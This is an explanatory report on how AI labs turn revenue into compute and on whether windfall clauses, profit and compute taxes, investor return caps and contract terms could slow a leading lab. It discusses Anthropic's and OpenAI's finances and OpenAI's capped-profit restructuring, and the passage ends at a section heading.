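# Policy and contractual limits on converting AI profits into more compute

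## How AI revenue becomes computing power, and what it means for a limit to bind

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sell the use of their models and spend much of the revenue on compute, meaning the computing power that trains and runs AI models and the chips and data centres that supply it. More compute usually lets a company build better models and serve more customers, which brings in revenue to buy still more compute. A company can pull away from its rivals by going through this cycle faster than they do. Researchers, lawmakers and some AI companies have proposed ways to slow the cycle, including promises to give away very large profits, taxes, caps on investors' returns, licences and agreements to slow down together. Whether any of these would hold back the leader (the company with the most compute, or the fastest growing) depends on how companies turn money into chips.

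### From sales to chips

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, earn revenue from subscriptions and from businesses that pay for each use of a model. Part of that money covers the cost of serving those customers. Reinvestment is the part of the remainder that a company spends on more compute rather than paying it to its owners or keeping it as cash.

Both companies mostly rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware and finances. Google and Meta, which also develop models, mostly own theirs. Someone has to buy the hardware either way. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical data centre drawing one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9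 billion a year to run.

Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so a lab orders compute based on revenue it hopes to have later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the risk early in 2026 in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, a pace that would take it to $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Amodei said that a company that ordered $1 trillion a year of compute on that forecast, and then took in $800 billion, would go bankrupt, and that no hedge could save it. Anthropic therefore orders less compute than its most hopeful forecast would justify, which slows the conversion of revenue into compute even without a policy limit.

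A lab can also use outside financing to spend more on compute than it has in cash. In November 2025 Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) and announced $50 billion of spending on American compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces where the money came from. Investors led by funds managed by Apollo committed to lend $34.5 billion to a company that exists only for this deal. That company buys racks of Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and Anthropic's lease payments repay them. Broadcom, which ships the chips, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the backed debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without backing. Another $15.2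 billion of loans pays for five data centres to house the racks, with Google supporting the rent.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate constraint on the largest labs' compute. The evidence here is a single case, from a time when Anthropic's revenue was rising very fast, and most of the money depended on guarantees from suppliers who gain from the sale. Still, lenders advanced $4.5 billion on little more than Anthropic's promise to pay and the resale value of the chips. Labs can also sell shares. Anthropic registered to sell them on the stock market with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and OpenAI was raising money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

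### Profit, cash and hardware in the accounts

Several of the proposed limits depend on a company's profit, but profit is a poor guide to how much compute a company can buy. Revenue is the amount a company earns from sales in a given period. Operating costs are the expenses of running the business in that period, such as salaries, electricity, marketing and rented computers. Profit is revenue minus costs, as accounting or tax rules count them. Cash flow is the money that comes in minus the money that goes out.

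Buying hardware changes these measures by different amounts in a given year. Capital spending means buying equipment and buildings that last for years. The cash leaves at once, but accountants spread the cost over the years of use, and each year's share is called depreciation. If a company pays $10 billion for servers and spreads the cost evenly over five years, its cash falls by $10 billion in the first year and its profit by only $2 billion. Tax rules may let it deduct the cost much sooner.

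In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion, an operating loss of $9.3 billion, and a net loss of over $21.3 billion, which includes items outside the running of the business. Yet it used only about $3.7 billion of cash. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* explains much of the gap between the losses and the cash used: $12.4 billion of the net loss came from revaluing investors' rights on paper, and more than $2.3 billion of the costs was staff pay in shares.

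When an AI lab rents compute, the rent counts as an operating cost, while the cloud company that bought the chips records them as capital spending. TechSpot reported that OpenAI paid Microsoft, one of its cloud suppliers, $10.59 billion in such rent from its research and development budget in 2025. A rule that counted only a lab's own capital spending would therefore miss most of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

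Amodei gave Patel a toy model in which profit comes largely from errors in forecasting demand. A lab pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half to serve customers, which supports $150 billion of revenue, and half to train new models, and it makes a profit of $50 billion. If customers want less than the lab expected and revenue is only $90 billion, serving them takes $30 billion of compute at the same ratio. The lab then loses $10 billion but has $70 billion of compute for research instead of the planned $50 billion. The numbers are stylised, and Amodei runs one of the companies concerned, but the logic holds for any firm that must order its compute before it knows its sales, so a lab can lose money in the same year that it has the most compute for building its next model.

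### A simple model of the loop

The loop comes down to one line of arithmetic. Let K be the value of the compute a company has at its disposal, in dollars. Each dollar of it earns revenue r per year. A share m of that revenue is left after operating costs, and the company reinvests a share s of what is left. Meanwhile the hardware loses a fraction d of its value each year. The growth rate of K is then

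g = s·m·r − d

Here m leaves out depreciation, because d already covers it, and the cost of new compute, because the surplus pays for it. If a lab rents compute, the model treats the rent as a purchase.

If r = 1.0, m = 0.7, s = 1 and d = 0.25, a company with $100 billion of hardware earns $100 billion in a year and spends $30 billion of it on running costs. It puts the remaining $70 billion into new hardware, while the old hardware loses $25 billion in value. The stock grows by $45 billion, so g = 0.45. If the company reinvests continuously, K doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.45 = 1.54 years, or about 18 months. If it bought hardware only once a year, doubling would take about 22 months.

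The value of d is a reasonable assumption. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. New chips therefore do 1.3 times as much work per dollar as chips bought a year earlier, which alone would lower the price of the older chips by about 23%. The same progress makes a company's computing power grow faster than the dollar value of its hardware.

If loans and share sales bring in a fraction f of K each year, the formula becomes g = s·m·r + f − d. In the worked case, $30 billion of new money a year would raise g from 0.45 to 0.75 and cut the doubling time to about 11 months, though interest on the loans would later reduce the surplus. Higher chip prices would slow growth. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that hourly chip rental prices had risen by about 30% that year. If purchase prices rose by as much, the company's $70 billion would buy what $54 billion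 bought before, g would fall to about 0.29, and doubling would take nearly two and a half years.

### How fast the labs have been growing

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, Dina (2026) reported for The Next Web in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. That is about $2.09 in costs for each dollar of revenue. The adjusted loss excludes share-based staff pay, which came to a further $2.6 billion according to a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

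Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. That is growth of about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The estimate covers new chips worldwide and does not directly measure any one company's stock. For individual companies, Epoch AI tracks spending on compute, which has been growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

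The worked case, at 45% a year, is far slower than this, and its r = 1.0 is probably still too high. Anthropic's revenue in that quarter was $16.96 billion, Dina reported, or about $1.70 for each dollar of compute spending. Amodei put the yearly cost of a gigawatt at $10–15 billion. At Anthropic's ratio, a gigawatt would earn $17–25 billion a year, against the $38 billion it costs to build, which puts r between 0.45 and 0.67. With m and d as before, g would be 0.06 to 0.22. This calculation is rough, because the figures don't cover exactly the same things. But it suggests that a lab relying on its own earnings would grow quite slowly, and that the pace of recent years has required either rapidly rising revenue or outside money.

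The largest labs have been reinvesting more than they earn, most clearly OpenAI. Anthropic did so in 2025, when it had an operating loss of more than $8 billion, as Almazora (2026) reported in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. By 2026 it was much closer to covering its costs, with an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. It had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But Mowshowitz also counts roughly $800 billion of commitments to pay for future compute, which Anthropic can meet only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep lending. The cloud companies' finances are stretched too. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet,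 Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

### Where a limit can act

There are five places in the loop where a limit can take hold:

- Profit. A tax, or a promise to give away very large profits, takes part of the surplus and so lowers s. It takes nothing from a company that reports no profit.
- Payouts to investors. A cap on returns restricts what owners can take out. On its own that leaves more money inside the company, and may even raise s. It slows growth only if investors respond by putting in less, which lowers f.
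- Finance and deals. A competition authority that blocks a cloud partnership, or a contract that restricts borrowing, lowers f or keeps the company away from a supplier.
- Purchases of hardware. A ceiling on the chips a company may buy or rent acts on K directly, however much money the company has.
- Use of hardware. A rule about how large a training run may be, or which models a company may sell, leaves the chips where they are. It can still lower r, and through r the later growth of K.

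OpenAI's accounts in late 2026 showed no profit, so a limit on profit would have had no effect at that point. The company was paying for its growth with outside financing, and a limit on financing would have affected that funding.

### When a limit binds

A limit binds if it leaves the leader with less compute than it would otherwise have had. Amodei's fear of bankruptcy, lenders' terms and the number of chips that factories can make already restrict compute, so a limit looser than all of these changes nothing. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. A ceiling of 10 gigawatts would not bind either company at that size, but it would bind both within a year if they kept growing 2.5-fold a year. A tax that takes $10 billion from a company also does not bind if the company borrows another $10 billion and buys the same chips.

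Lowering the leader's total compute doesn't necessarily lower its share of the world's compute. People who fear what a very large model could do will care about the total, while those who fear that one company will dominate the rest will care more about the share. A limit that slowed every company equally would reduce the leader's total but not its share. A limit on the leader alone would reduce both, but if chips are scarce, its rivals would buy the ones it gave up, and the world would have as much compute as before.

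Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch's illustration, the two companies start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five, after which their compute could grow little faster than chip production. A rule that held them to the world's growth rate from the start would bind, keeping their share at 20%, though their compute would still triple every year.

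## Sharing or taxing very large AI profits

If AI systems take over most paid work, a handful of companies could collect much of the income that now goes to wages. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) makes a detailed case for giving the public a share of it. The paper argues that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and that great wealth buys political influence, which the owners of a dominant AI company might hold for a very long time. The public has also paid for much of the basic research behind AI and for the education of its engineers, and it bears many of the risks. *The Windfall Clause* recommends settling the terms early, because a company that already earns trillions of dollars has more to lose by sharing and more to spend on lobbying.

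A company can't buy chips with money it gives away, so a levy on profits might also slow the leader. That depends on how large profits must be before the levy starts, whether the company can avoid paying, and above all what its accountants count as profit.

### The windfall clause

A company that signs a windfall clause makes a binding promise to donate part of its profits if they ever become extremely large. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*. O'Keefe and colleagues, then mostly at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, worked it out as a contract. The profit threshold is set relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so it rises as the world economy grows. Profit means income before income taxes, as reported in the consolidated accounts of the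 company and its subsidiaries.

World output for 2026 was $126.3 trillion in the April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). The October forecasts raised it above $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). At $128 trillion, the schedule that O’Keefe and colleagues use as an illustration looks like this:

| Slice of yearly profit, as a share of world output | The same slice in 2026 dollars | Share of the slice given away |
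|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $128 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $128 billion to $1.28 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.28 trillion to $12.8 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.8 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of $500 billion would owe nothing on the first $128 billion and 1% of the other $372 billion. That is $3.7 billion, or 0.7% of its profit. With a profit of $2 trillion, it would owe $11.5 billion on the portion between $128 billion and $1.28 trillion, plus 20% of the remaining $720 billion, or $144 billion. The total of $155.5 billion is 7.8% of its profit.

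These thresholds are very high. When the proposal was published, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose profits reached the 1% slice, and the paper found no company in history that had reached the 20% slice. Anthropic would owe nothing even if all its revenue, about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter 2026 rate, were profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues deliberately keep the terms mild so that a company that signs can stay competitive with companies that don't. They say the payments should not force its reinvestment down to unacceptably low levels. They also want the total owed to rise smoothly, so that earning more always leaves the company with more. The 1% slice is mainly meant to get the system working while the sums are small. It also creates evidence that the company meant to be bound, which would help in court later.

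The money would go to independent bodies called distributors. The paper sketches three: a Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, a Windfall Trust that comes close to paying everyone a basic income, and an AI for Good Fund. It leaves open how to divide the money between countries. It expresses doubt that all the money should be paid out as cash, since some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, appear to do more good per dollar. The public might elect some of the people in charge of the distributors, or have the right to sue them.

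### Why a company might sign

Directors must act in their company's interests, so it isn't clear that they may promise away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues look mainly at Delaware, where a large share of major American corporations are incorporated. Courts there usually defer to directors' business judgement. For donations, they also consider whether the amount is reasonable, and they look for guidance to federal tax law, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. Under the illustrative schedule, the payments would exceed 10% of profit once profit passed about 1.9% of world output.

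The paper answers that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. It compares the promise to the stock options Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2005, which were a reasonable grant at the time regardless of what they were later worth. Investors valued the company at only $100 million that year, and Zuckerberg exercised the options in 2012 and 2013 for over $5.3 billion before tax.

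To show how small the expected cost could be, they imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. They put the cost of signing at about $650 million after discounting at 10% a year, which is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They reach that figure by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives $1.08 billion.

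Signing would cost far more for a company that is closer to a windfall. If a company in 2026 saw a 10% chance of earning $2 trillion a year from 2031 onwards, signing would cost it about $106 billion at the same discount rate. That would be hard to defend as an ordinary charitable gift. The legal and business arguments both depend on a windfall being remote, so they are weakest for the company most likely to earn one. O'Keefe and colleagues recognize this difficulty and call the project time-sensitive because of it.

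The authors say a company that signs the clause could gain goodwill among customers, easier recruitment, and protection from politicians. They cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. If the alternative is a punishing tax or nationalisation, the clause may cost the owners little. These are plausible reasons to sign, but they mostly come from research on ordinary corporate philanthropy, where the sums are far smaller.

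Investors are a harder problem because they might prefer to fund a rival that hasn't signed, which would leave the more public-spirited company with less capital. This is the only way a windfall clause could slow a company's growth years before any windfall. The paper treats it as a defect to fix, and suggests that the company could pay in shares instead of cash and give new investors a prior claim on the profits.

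### When rivals would all join

The clause might also change how companies race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's earlier model of a technology race to examine when competing companies would gain by signing.

In the model, each of n companies has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ. Each chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a company's score is c − s, and the company with the highest score wins. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster, and a disaster leaves every company with nothing. A number e, which the authors call enmity, measures how much a company minds losing: if e = 0.4, a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster. When the companies know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety depends on Δ, its lead over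 the runner-up:

s = Δ/e if Δ is smaller than e, and s = 1 otherwise.

Close races are therefore dangerous. Now suppose every company pledges to donate a share τ of the prize, and let d measure how much the companies dislike the donations. If d = 0, they value a donated dollar as much as one they keep, and if d = 1, they consider the donation as bad as a disaster. The pledge multiplies the value of the prize by 1 − τd and enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). The prize is worth a little less, but losing is much less bad, so the winner can take more care.

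For example, let Δ = 0.2, e = 0.5 and d = 0.2. Without a clause, the winner chooses s = 0.4 and has an expected payoff of 0.40. If every company pledges half the prize, enmity falls to 0.28, safety rises to 0.72, and the winner's expected payoff rises to 0.65. A pledge of 65% raises safety to 1 and the payoff to 0.87. The winner is better off even after giving away most of the prize, because without the clause it would probably have ended up with nothing.

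Bova and colleagues find that in their standard case (two companies, μ = 2 and e = 0.5), both companies gain from pledging the whole prize as long as d is no more than about 0.4. The range of acceptable clauses widens as the race becomes more dangerous, whether because there are more companies, their capabilities are closer together, or they mind losing more. Bova and colleagues also consider "late" clauses, which companies sign after learning who is ahead. If d is 0.5 or less and the leader isn't already fully safe, some late clause benefits everyone.

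The model makes strong assumptions. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so none can leave the sacrifice to the others. There is a single winner, it keeps its promise, and nobody can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. Capabilities are fixed, so revenue never buys more compute. If the clause slows the leader in this model, it does so by giving the leader a reason to spend more time on safety, and no money has to be paid first.

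A leader whose advantage Δ is at least as large as e has no reason to join, because it already chooses s = 1 and a clause would only take away part of its prize. This weakens Bova and colleagues' claim that companies which sign early would not want to leave once they learn their positions. In their standard case, the chance that the gap between two random capabilities is at least 0.5 is (1 − 0.5/2)², or 56%, so more than half the time the leader would be better off without any clause it had signed. They note, though, that a leader would want to weaken a strong early clause. A company whose computing power compounds faster than its rivals' is building the kind of lead that gives it this motive.

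### Whether a court could make the company pay

In a comment on the EA Forum, a discussion site, Greenman asked whether a court might set damages for breaking a profit-sharing contract by what the contract was worth on the day of signing, when a windfall looked unlikely. If so, a company that later made a windfall would pay far less by breaking the contract than by keeping it, and shareholders would push the directors to break it.

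John Bridge, then a law student, took up the point for English law in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*. The usual remedy for a broken contract is money. Courts try to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word, but they ignore losses that are only "remote speculation". A judge might well treat a claim that a company is about to earn 1% of world output as speculation until it happens. A court can instead order the company to carry out the contract (specific performance), but it won't do so if it thinks money is an adequate remedy, or if the order would force the company to break a contract with an outsider who acted in good faith.

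A company could still avoid the clause by selling a division before it produces a windfall. Suppose the main shareholder of company A privately believes that one of its divisions has an 80% chance of producing a windfall soon. A sells the division to company B, which has not signed such a contract, in return for shares in B, and gives those shares to its own shareholders. Few outsiders share the belief, so the price is low and A's recorded profit barely rises. To undo the damage, the charity that signed the contract with A would have to prove what the division was really worth, that this was enough to trigger the clause, that A broke its obligations deliberately or negligently, and that B acted in bad faith.

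Even without such a scheme, a company might refuse to pay and fight the claim in court. The $2 trillion company in the earlier example owes $155.5 billion. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, refusing costs it about $78 billion on average, plus legal fees.

Bridge suggests several fixes but doubts most of them. A panel of experts could value the loss instead of sceptical judges, but the company would try to fill the panel with people who expect little from AI. The contract could state that a windfall is not a remote possibility, but a court might strike that out as a penalty. Paying in a special class of shares looks more promising, because English courts treat some shares as unique and are more willing to order a company to hand them over.

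O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that American courts would enforce such a charitable promise against a company, that the clause can cover subsidiaries, and that a company may not pay dividends out of money it already owes. If the company sells its AI, the sale price counts as profit, so a sale at full value would bring the charity at least as much as before. Bridge replies that a buyer who can wait longer for a return, such as a government, might pay more than the AI is worth to the company, and that managers and shareholders often prefer cash now. He also concedes that courts would not doubt profits the company has already made, and that his model leaves out the damage to the company's reputation.

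The objection is therefore strong against a company that acts before its profits reach the trigger, and much weaker afterwards. It also comes from a student, who recommended getting a barrister's opinion. He had planned to cover seven jurisdictions but shelved the project in 2023.

In a companion post, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, Bridge raises a risk from competition law. If many labs signed windfall clauses and publicised it, the British competition authority might see an unlawful understanding among rivals, because each signatory would have less money to reinvest in research and so would put less pressure on the others. The agreements would then be void, and fines could reach 10% of worldwide turnover. Bridge thinks this unlikely, but the more a clause limited reinvestment, the more exposed it would be to this challenge.

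### How reinvestment makes profit disappear

A company doesn't need a clever lawyer to avoid a levy on profit. It can buy compute.

A company with $500 billion in annual revenue and $150 billion in operating costs has $350 billion left. If it spends all of that on hardware and its accountants spread the cost evenly over five years, they deduct $70 billion in the first year, and its accounting profit is $280 billion. If tax law lets it deduct the full price at once, its taxable profit is zero.

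Renting has a similar effect. If the company spends its whole $350 billion surplus on compute that it rents and uses within the year, the full amount is an operating cost, and its profit is zero in both its accounts and its tax return. It owns none of the machines at the end of the year, but because a year's rent would be only a fraction of the purchase price, it may have used far more chips during the year than the company that bought them.

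The size of the accounting profit also depends on growth. If the buyer's revenue, costs and purchases stay the same each year, its yearly depreciation rises to $350 billion by the fifth year and the accounting profit falls to zero. If all three double every year, depreciation settles at about 39% of current purchases, and the company keeps reporting a profit of 43% of revenue. A levy on accounting profit would therefore reach a fast-growing leader that owns its chips but might not reach one that rents them, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

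The table shows what five levies would take from the company in the first year if it pays each levy out of its $350 billion surplus and spends the rest on compute. The excess-profits tax is 50% of any profit above a 10% return on the hardware.

| Levy | Buys, with tax deductions over five years | Buys, with the full deduction at once | Spends the surplus on rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause, illustrative schedule | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | 0 |
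| Ordinary profit tax of 21% | $61 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Excess-profits tax of 50% | $144 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Cash-flow tax, any rate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute tax of 10% | $32 billion | $32 billion | $32 billion |

The windfall clause is based on the company's published accounts, so a generous tax deduction doesn't reduce what the company owes. Even so, the clause reduces the hardware budget by less than half a percent. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a badly designed clause would tempt companies into unnecessary capital spending to keep their profits down. But buying compute isn't wasteful for an AI company that wants more of it anyway, so a smoother schedule of rates would do little to discourage the spending.

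The paper also mentions basing payments on a company's stock market value, which is harder to reduce without angering shareholders. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is about 1% of world output, so a clause tied to market value could apply to it despite its losses. The paper notes the drawback that a company might have to pay in a year when it made no profit. A cash payment would then reduce the compute budget, while a payment in newly issued shares would leave it unchanged and give the public part of whatever the compute later earned.

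### Four ways to tax an AI company

An excess-profits tax applies a high rate to profits above a normal return on investment. If the company had to spread its deductions for hardware over five years, the tax would cut its hardware purchases from $350 billion to $206 billion. The company would owe no excess-profits tax if the law let it deduct the full cost in the first year, even if the rate rose from 50% to 90%.

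American law has moved in that direction. The tax act of July 2025 permanently restored the full first-year deduction for most equipment, including servers and chips, acquired after 19 January of that year. Under the ordinary 21% federal tax, deductions over five years would leave the company in the example with about $289 billion for hardware. The immediate write-off leaves it with all $350 billion, or 21% more, so a leader that reinvests everything can grow faster. In principle the write-off only delays the tax, because hardware already written off brings no deductions in later years. But if the company buys more each year than the year before, new deductions keep covering the old income, and the delay lasts as long as the growth does.

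A cash-flow tax is designed to let a company deduct the full price of new equipment immediately. The company pays tax on the money its business takes in minus the money it spends. At a rate of 50%, the government in effect bears half the cost of each investment and later collects half the return. Many economists like the tax because an investment that was worth making before it is still worth making after it. The tax can raise a great deal of money once the company starts to pay its owners, but until then it won't slow the leading AI company.

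Taxes on compute or on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, don't depend on profit. A 10% tax on compute spending leaves the company in the example with $318 billion of compute instead of $350 billion, whether it buys or rents. A token tax that applies only to tokens sold to customers lowers the revenue from each chip but doesn't affect training runs or internal research. A lab might respond by moving chips from customers to research, the opposite of what someone worried about very capable models would want. A compute tax falls on struggling competitors as well as on the leader, so a flat rate might leave the leader's share unchanged. A rate that rose with the amount of compute a company used would do more to reduce that share, though the company could then lower its tax by splitting its purchases among affiliates.

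### Sharing the gains or slowing the growth

Most people who propose these levies want to share the gains from AI, and several count on AI's growth to provide them. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposes long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it, and he also mentions giving everyone an account that holds capital. He wants to slow job losses, for example with tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, but he doesn't suggest slowing the growth of the labs' compute. He expects the difficulty in a world of powerful AI to be spreading the benefits rather than encouraging growth, and writes that fast growth "should create the tax base for shared prosperity".

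Amodei runs a company that would have to pay, which gives the proposal some credibility, but he doesn't give a rate or say how a tax on companies would define income. If the tax applied to taxable profit under the 2025 write-off rules, a lab that reinvested everything could owe nothing. A higher capital gains tax would fall on investors when they sold their shares. It would affect the labs only if investors put in less money as a result, and some investors might keep their shares for longer.

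In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood expect that governments that now depend on wage taxes will first have to rely more on consumption taxes. If AI systems later produce most of the economy's output and also consume much of it, taxing human consumption may no longer raise enough revenue. Korinek and Lockwood then treat taxing AI as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. Taking more now leaves a smaller stock to grow, so the best tax rate depends on how much people care about the future. Their analysis treats slower AI growth as a drawback. A government that wanted to hold back the leading AI developer for safety would count some of that lost growth as a benefit, so it would choose a higher rate than a government that only wanted revenue.

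O'Keefe and colleagues also want to raise revenue. They regard taxation as more legitimate than a private promise and probably easier to enforce, and they would let a well-designed global tax replace the windfall clause. For now they prefer the clause, mainly because a national tax would mostly benefit citizens of the country where the winning company is based.

A tax on compute is the only levy discussed here that would reliably apply to a leading AI company that reinvests all its earnings. A government that wanted to slow such a company would have to set the rate high enough to outweigh the extra money investors and lenders were willing to provide.

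## Capping investors' returns and writing limits into contracts

A company can also limit itself through the terms it offers investors. They agree to the terms when they buy in, so no law is needed. Founders can set the terms early, while the sacrifice still seems distant. And an investor whose return is capped at a fixed sum has no financial reason to want the company to keep growing once it can pay that sum.

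OpenAI capped its investors' returns in 2019 and removed the cap in 2025. Anthropic left its investors' returns uncapped and gave an independent trust a say in who sits on its board. Both companies also have long-term contracts with cloud companies, and some of the terms affect how much compute they can or must buy.

### OpenAI's capped-profit structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. By 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for cloud compute, which donations were unlikely to provide. To raise this money, OpenAI (2019) announced a partnership, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money while the non-profit's board kept control. It called this a capped-profit company because investors' returns would stop at a set multiple of their investment.

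The cap applied to investors and to employees with a stake in the partnership, and OpenAI negotiated each cap in advance. First-round investors, including Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, could receive up to 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps. In 2021 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the cap was in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, an online post that collects the public evidence.

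According to Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, the earliest investors and the employees were to be paid first, then Microsoft, and finally the non-profit, which would receive everything left after the others had reached their caps. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote on payouts.

If investors put in $1 billion at a cap of 100 times, they can receive $100 billion before the cap has any effect. If the company pays them $20 billion a year, they reach the cap after five years, and the non-profit receives the full $20 billion each year after that. This gives the public a much larger share than the windfall clause, which takes only a slice of very large profits, but the payments start late. TechCrunch pointed out at the time that even a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap applied.

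### Why the cap left money for chips

The cap applied only to money paid out to investors. If the company in the example spent its $20 billion a year on chips instead, after ten years it would have bought $200 billion of hardware, and its investors would still be $100 billion short of their cap. In the growth formula, s would stay at 1.

The cap could even encourage reinvestment. Once the company was worth enough to pay every investor in full, investors would gain nothing from further growth and would want their money soon. But the directors who voted on payouts had no stake in the company and answered to a non-profit that would own everything above the caps, so they had a reason to keep the money in the company and let it grow.

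A cap slows growth only if it discourages people from investing. For example, a $1 billion investment with a 5% chance of returning $500 billion and a 95% chance of returning nothing has an expected value of $25 billion. Capping returns at 100 times the investment lowers that to $5 billion, so investing is still worthwhile. Capping them at nine times lowers it to $450 million, which is less than the amount invested, so the investor stays away.

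A cap set as a multiple of each investment constrains a young company, whose backers hope for an enormous return on a long shot. The cap matters less as the company grows, and it constrains a leading company much less. At OpenAI's November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, the company would have to be worth more than $11 trillion before a new investor made nine times their money.

### How OpenAI removed the cap

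OpenAI loosened the cap before dropping it. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the 100-fold limit by 20% a year from 2025, to about 250-fold within five years.

Investors then began to make their funding conditional on a new structure. Those who joined a $6.6 billion round in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. SoftBank led a $40 billion round in 2025, on terms that let the total fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. These conditions are the best evidence that the old structure restricted OpenAI's growth. But it is hard to tell how much of that restriction came from the cap, because the restructuring also gave investors ordinary shares and opened the way to a stock market listing.

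OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its investors now hold shares with no limit on returns. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to everything above the caps. It received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant entitling it to more shares if OpenAI's value rises tenfold within 15 years. Microsoft held 27%.

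In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor (2025), defended the exchange by arguing that the Foundation now had a direct path to large resources and would grow richer as the company succeeded. This argument has some merit, because under the cap the non-profit would be paid last, and the company was reinvesting everything, so the non-profit might have waited decades for its first payment.

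Whether the non-profit gained by exchanging the cap for a 26% stake depends on how much OpenAI turns out to be worth. Suppose the old caps entitled investors and employees to $1 trillion in total (an invented figure). If the company eventually produced $1.2 trillion for its owners, the non-profit would have received $200 billion under the cap, compared with $312 billion from its stake. The two arrangements are equal at about $1.35 trillion. At $10 trillion, the non-profit would have received $9 trillion under the cap, compared with $2.6 trillion from its stake before counting the warrant. The Foundation therefore gave up most of its claim in the cases the cap was meant for, where OpenAI becomes extraordinarily rich.

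The exchange makes little direct difference to OpenAI's compute budget. Taylor announced that the Foundation would first focus on a $25 billion commitment to health research and protecting society from AI risks. The Foundation can raise that money by selling shares to other investors, which takes no cash out of the company.

### The attorneys general and the critics

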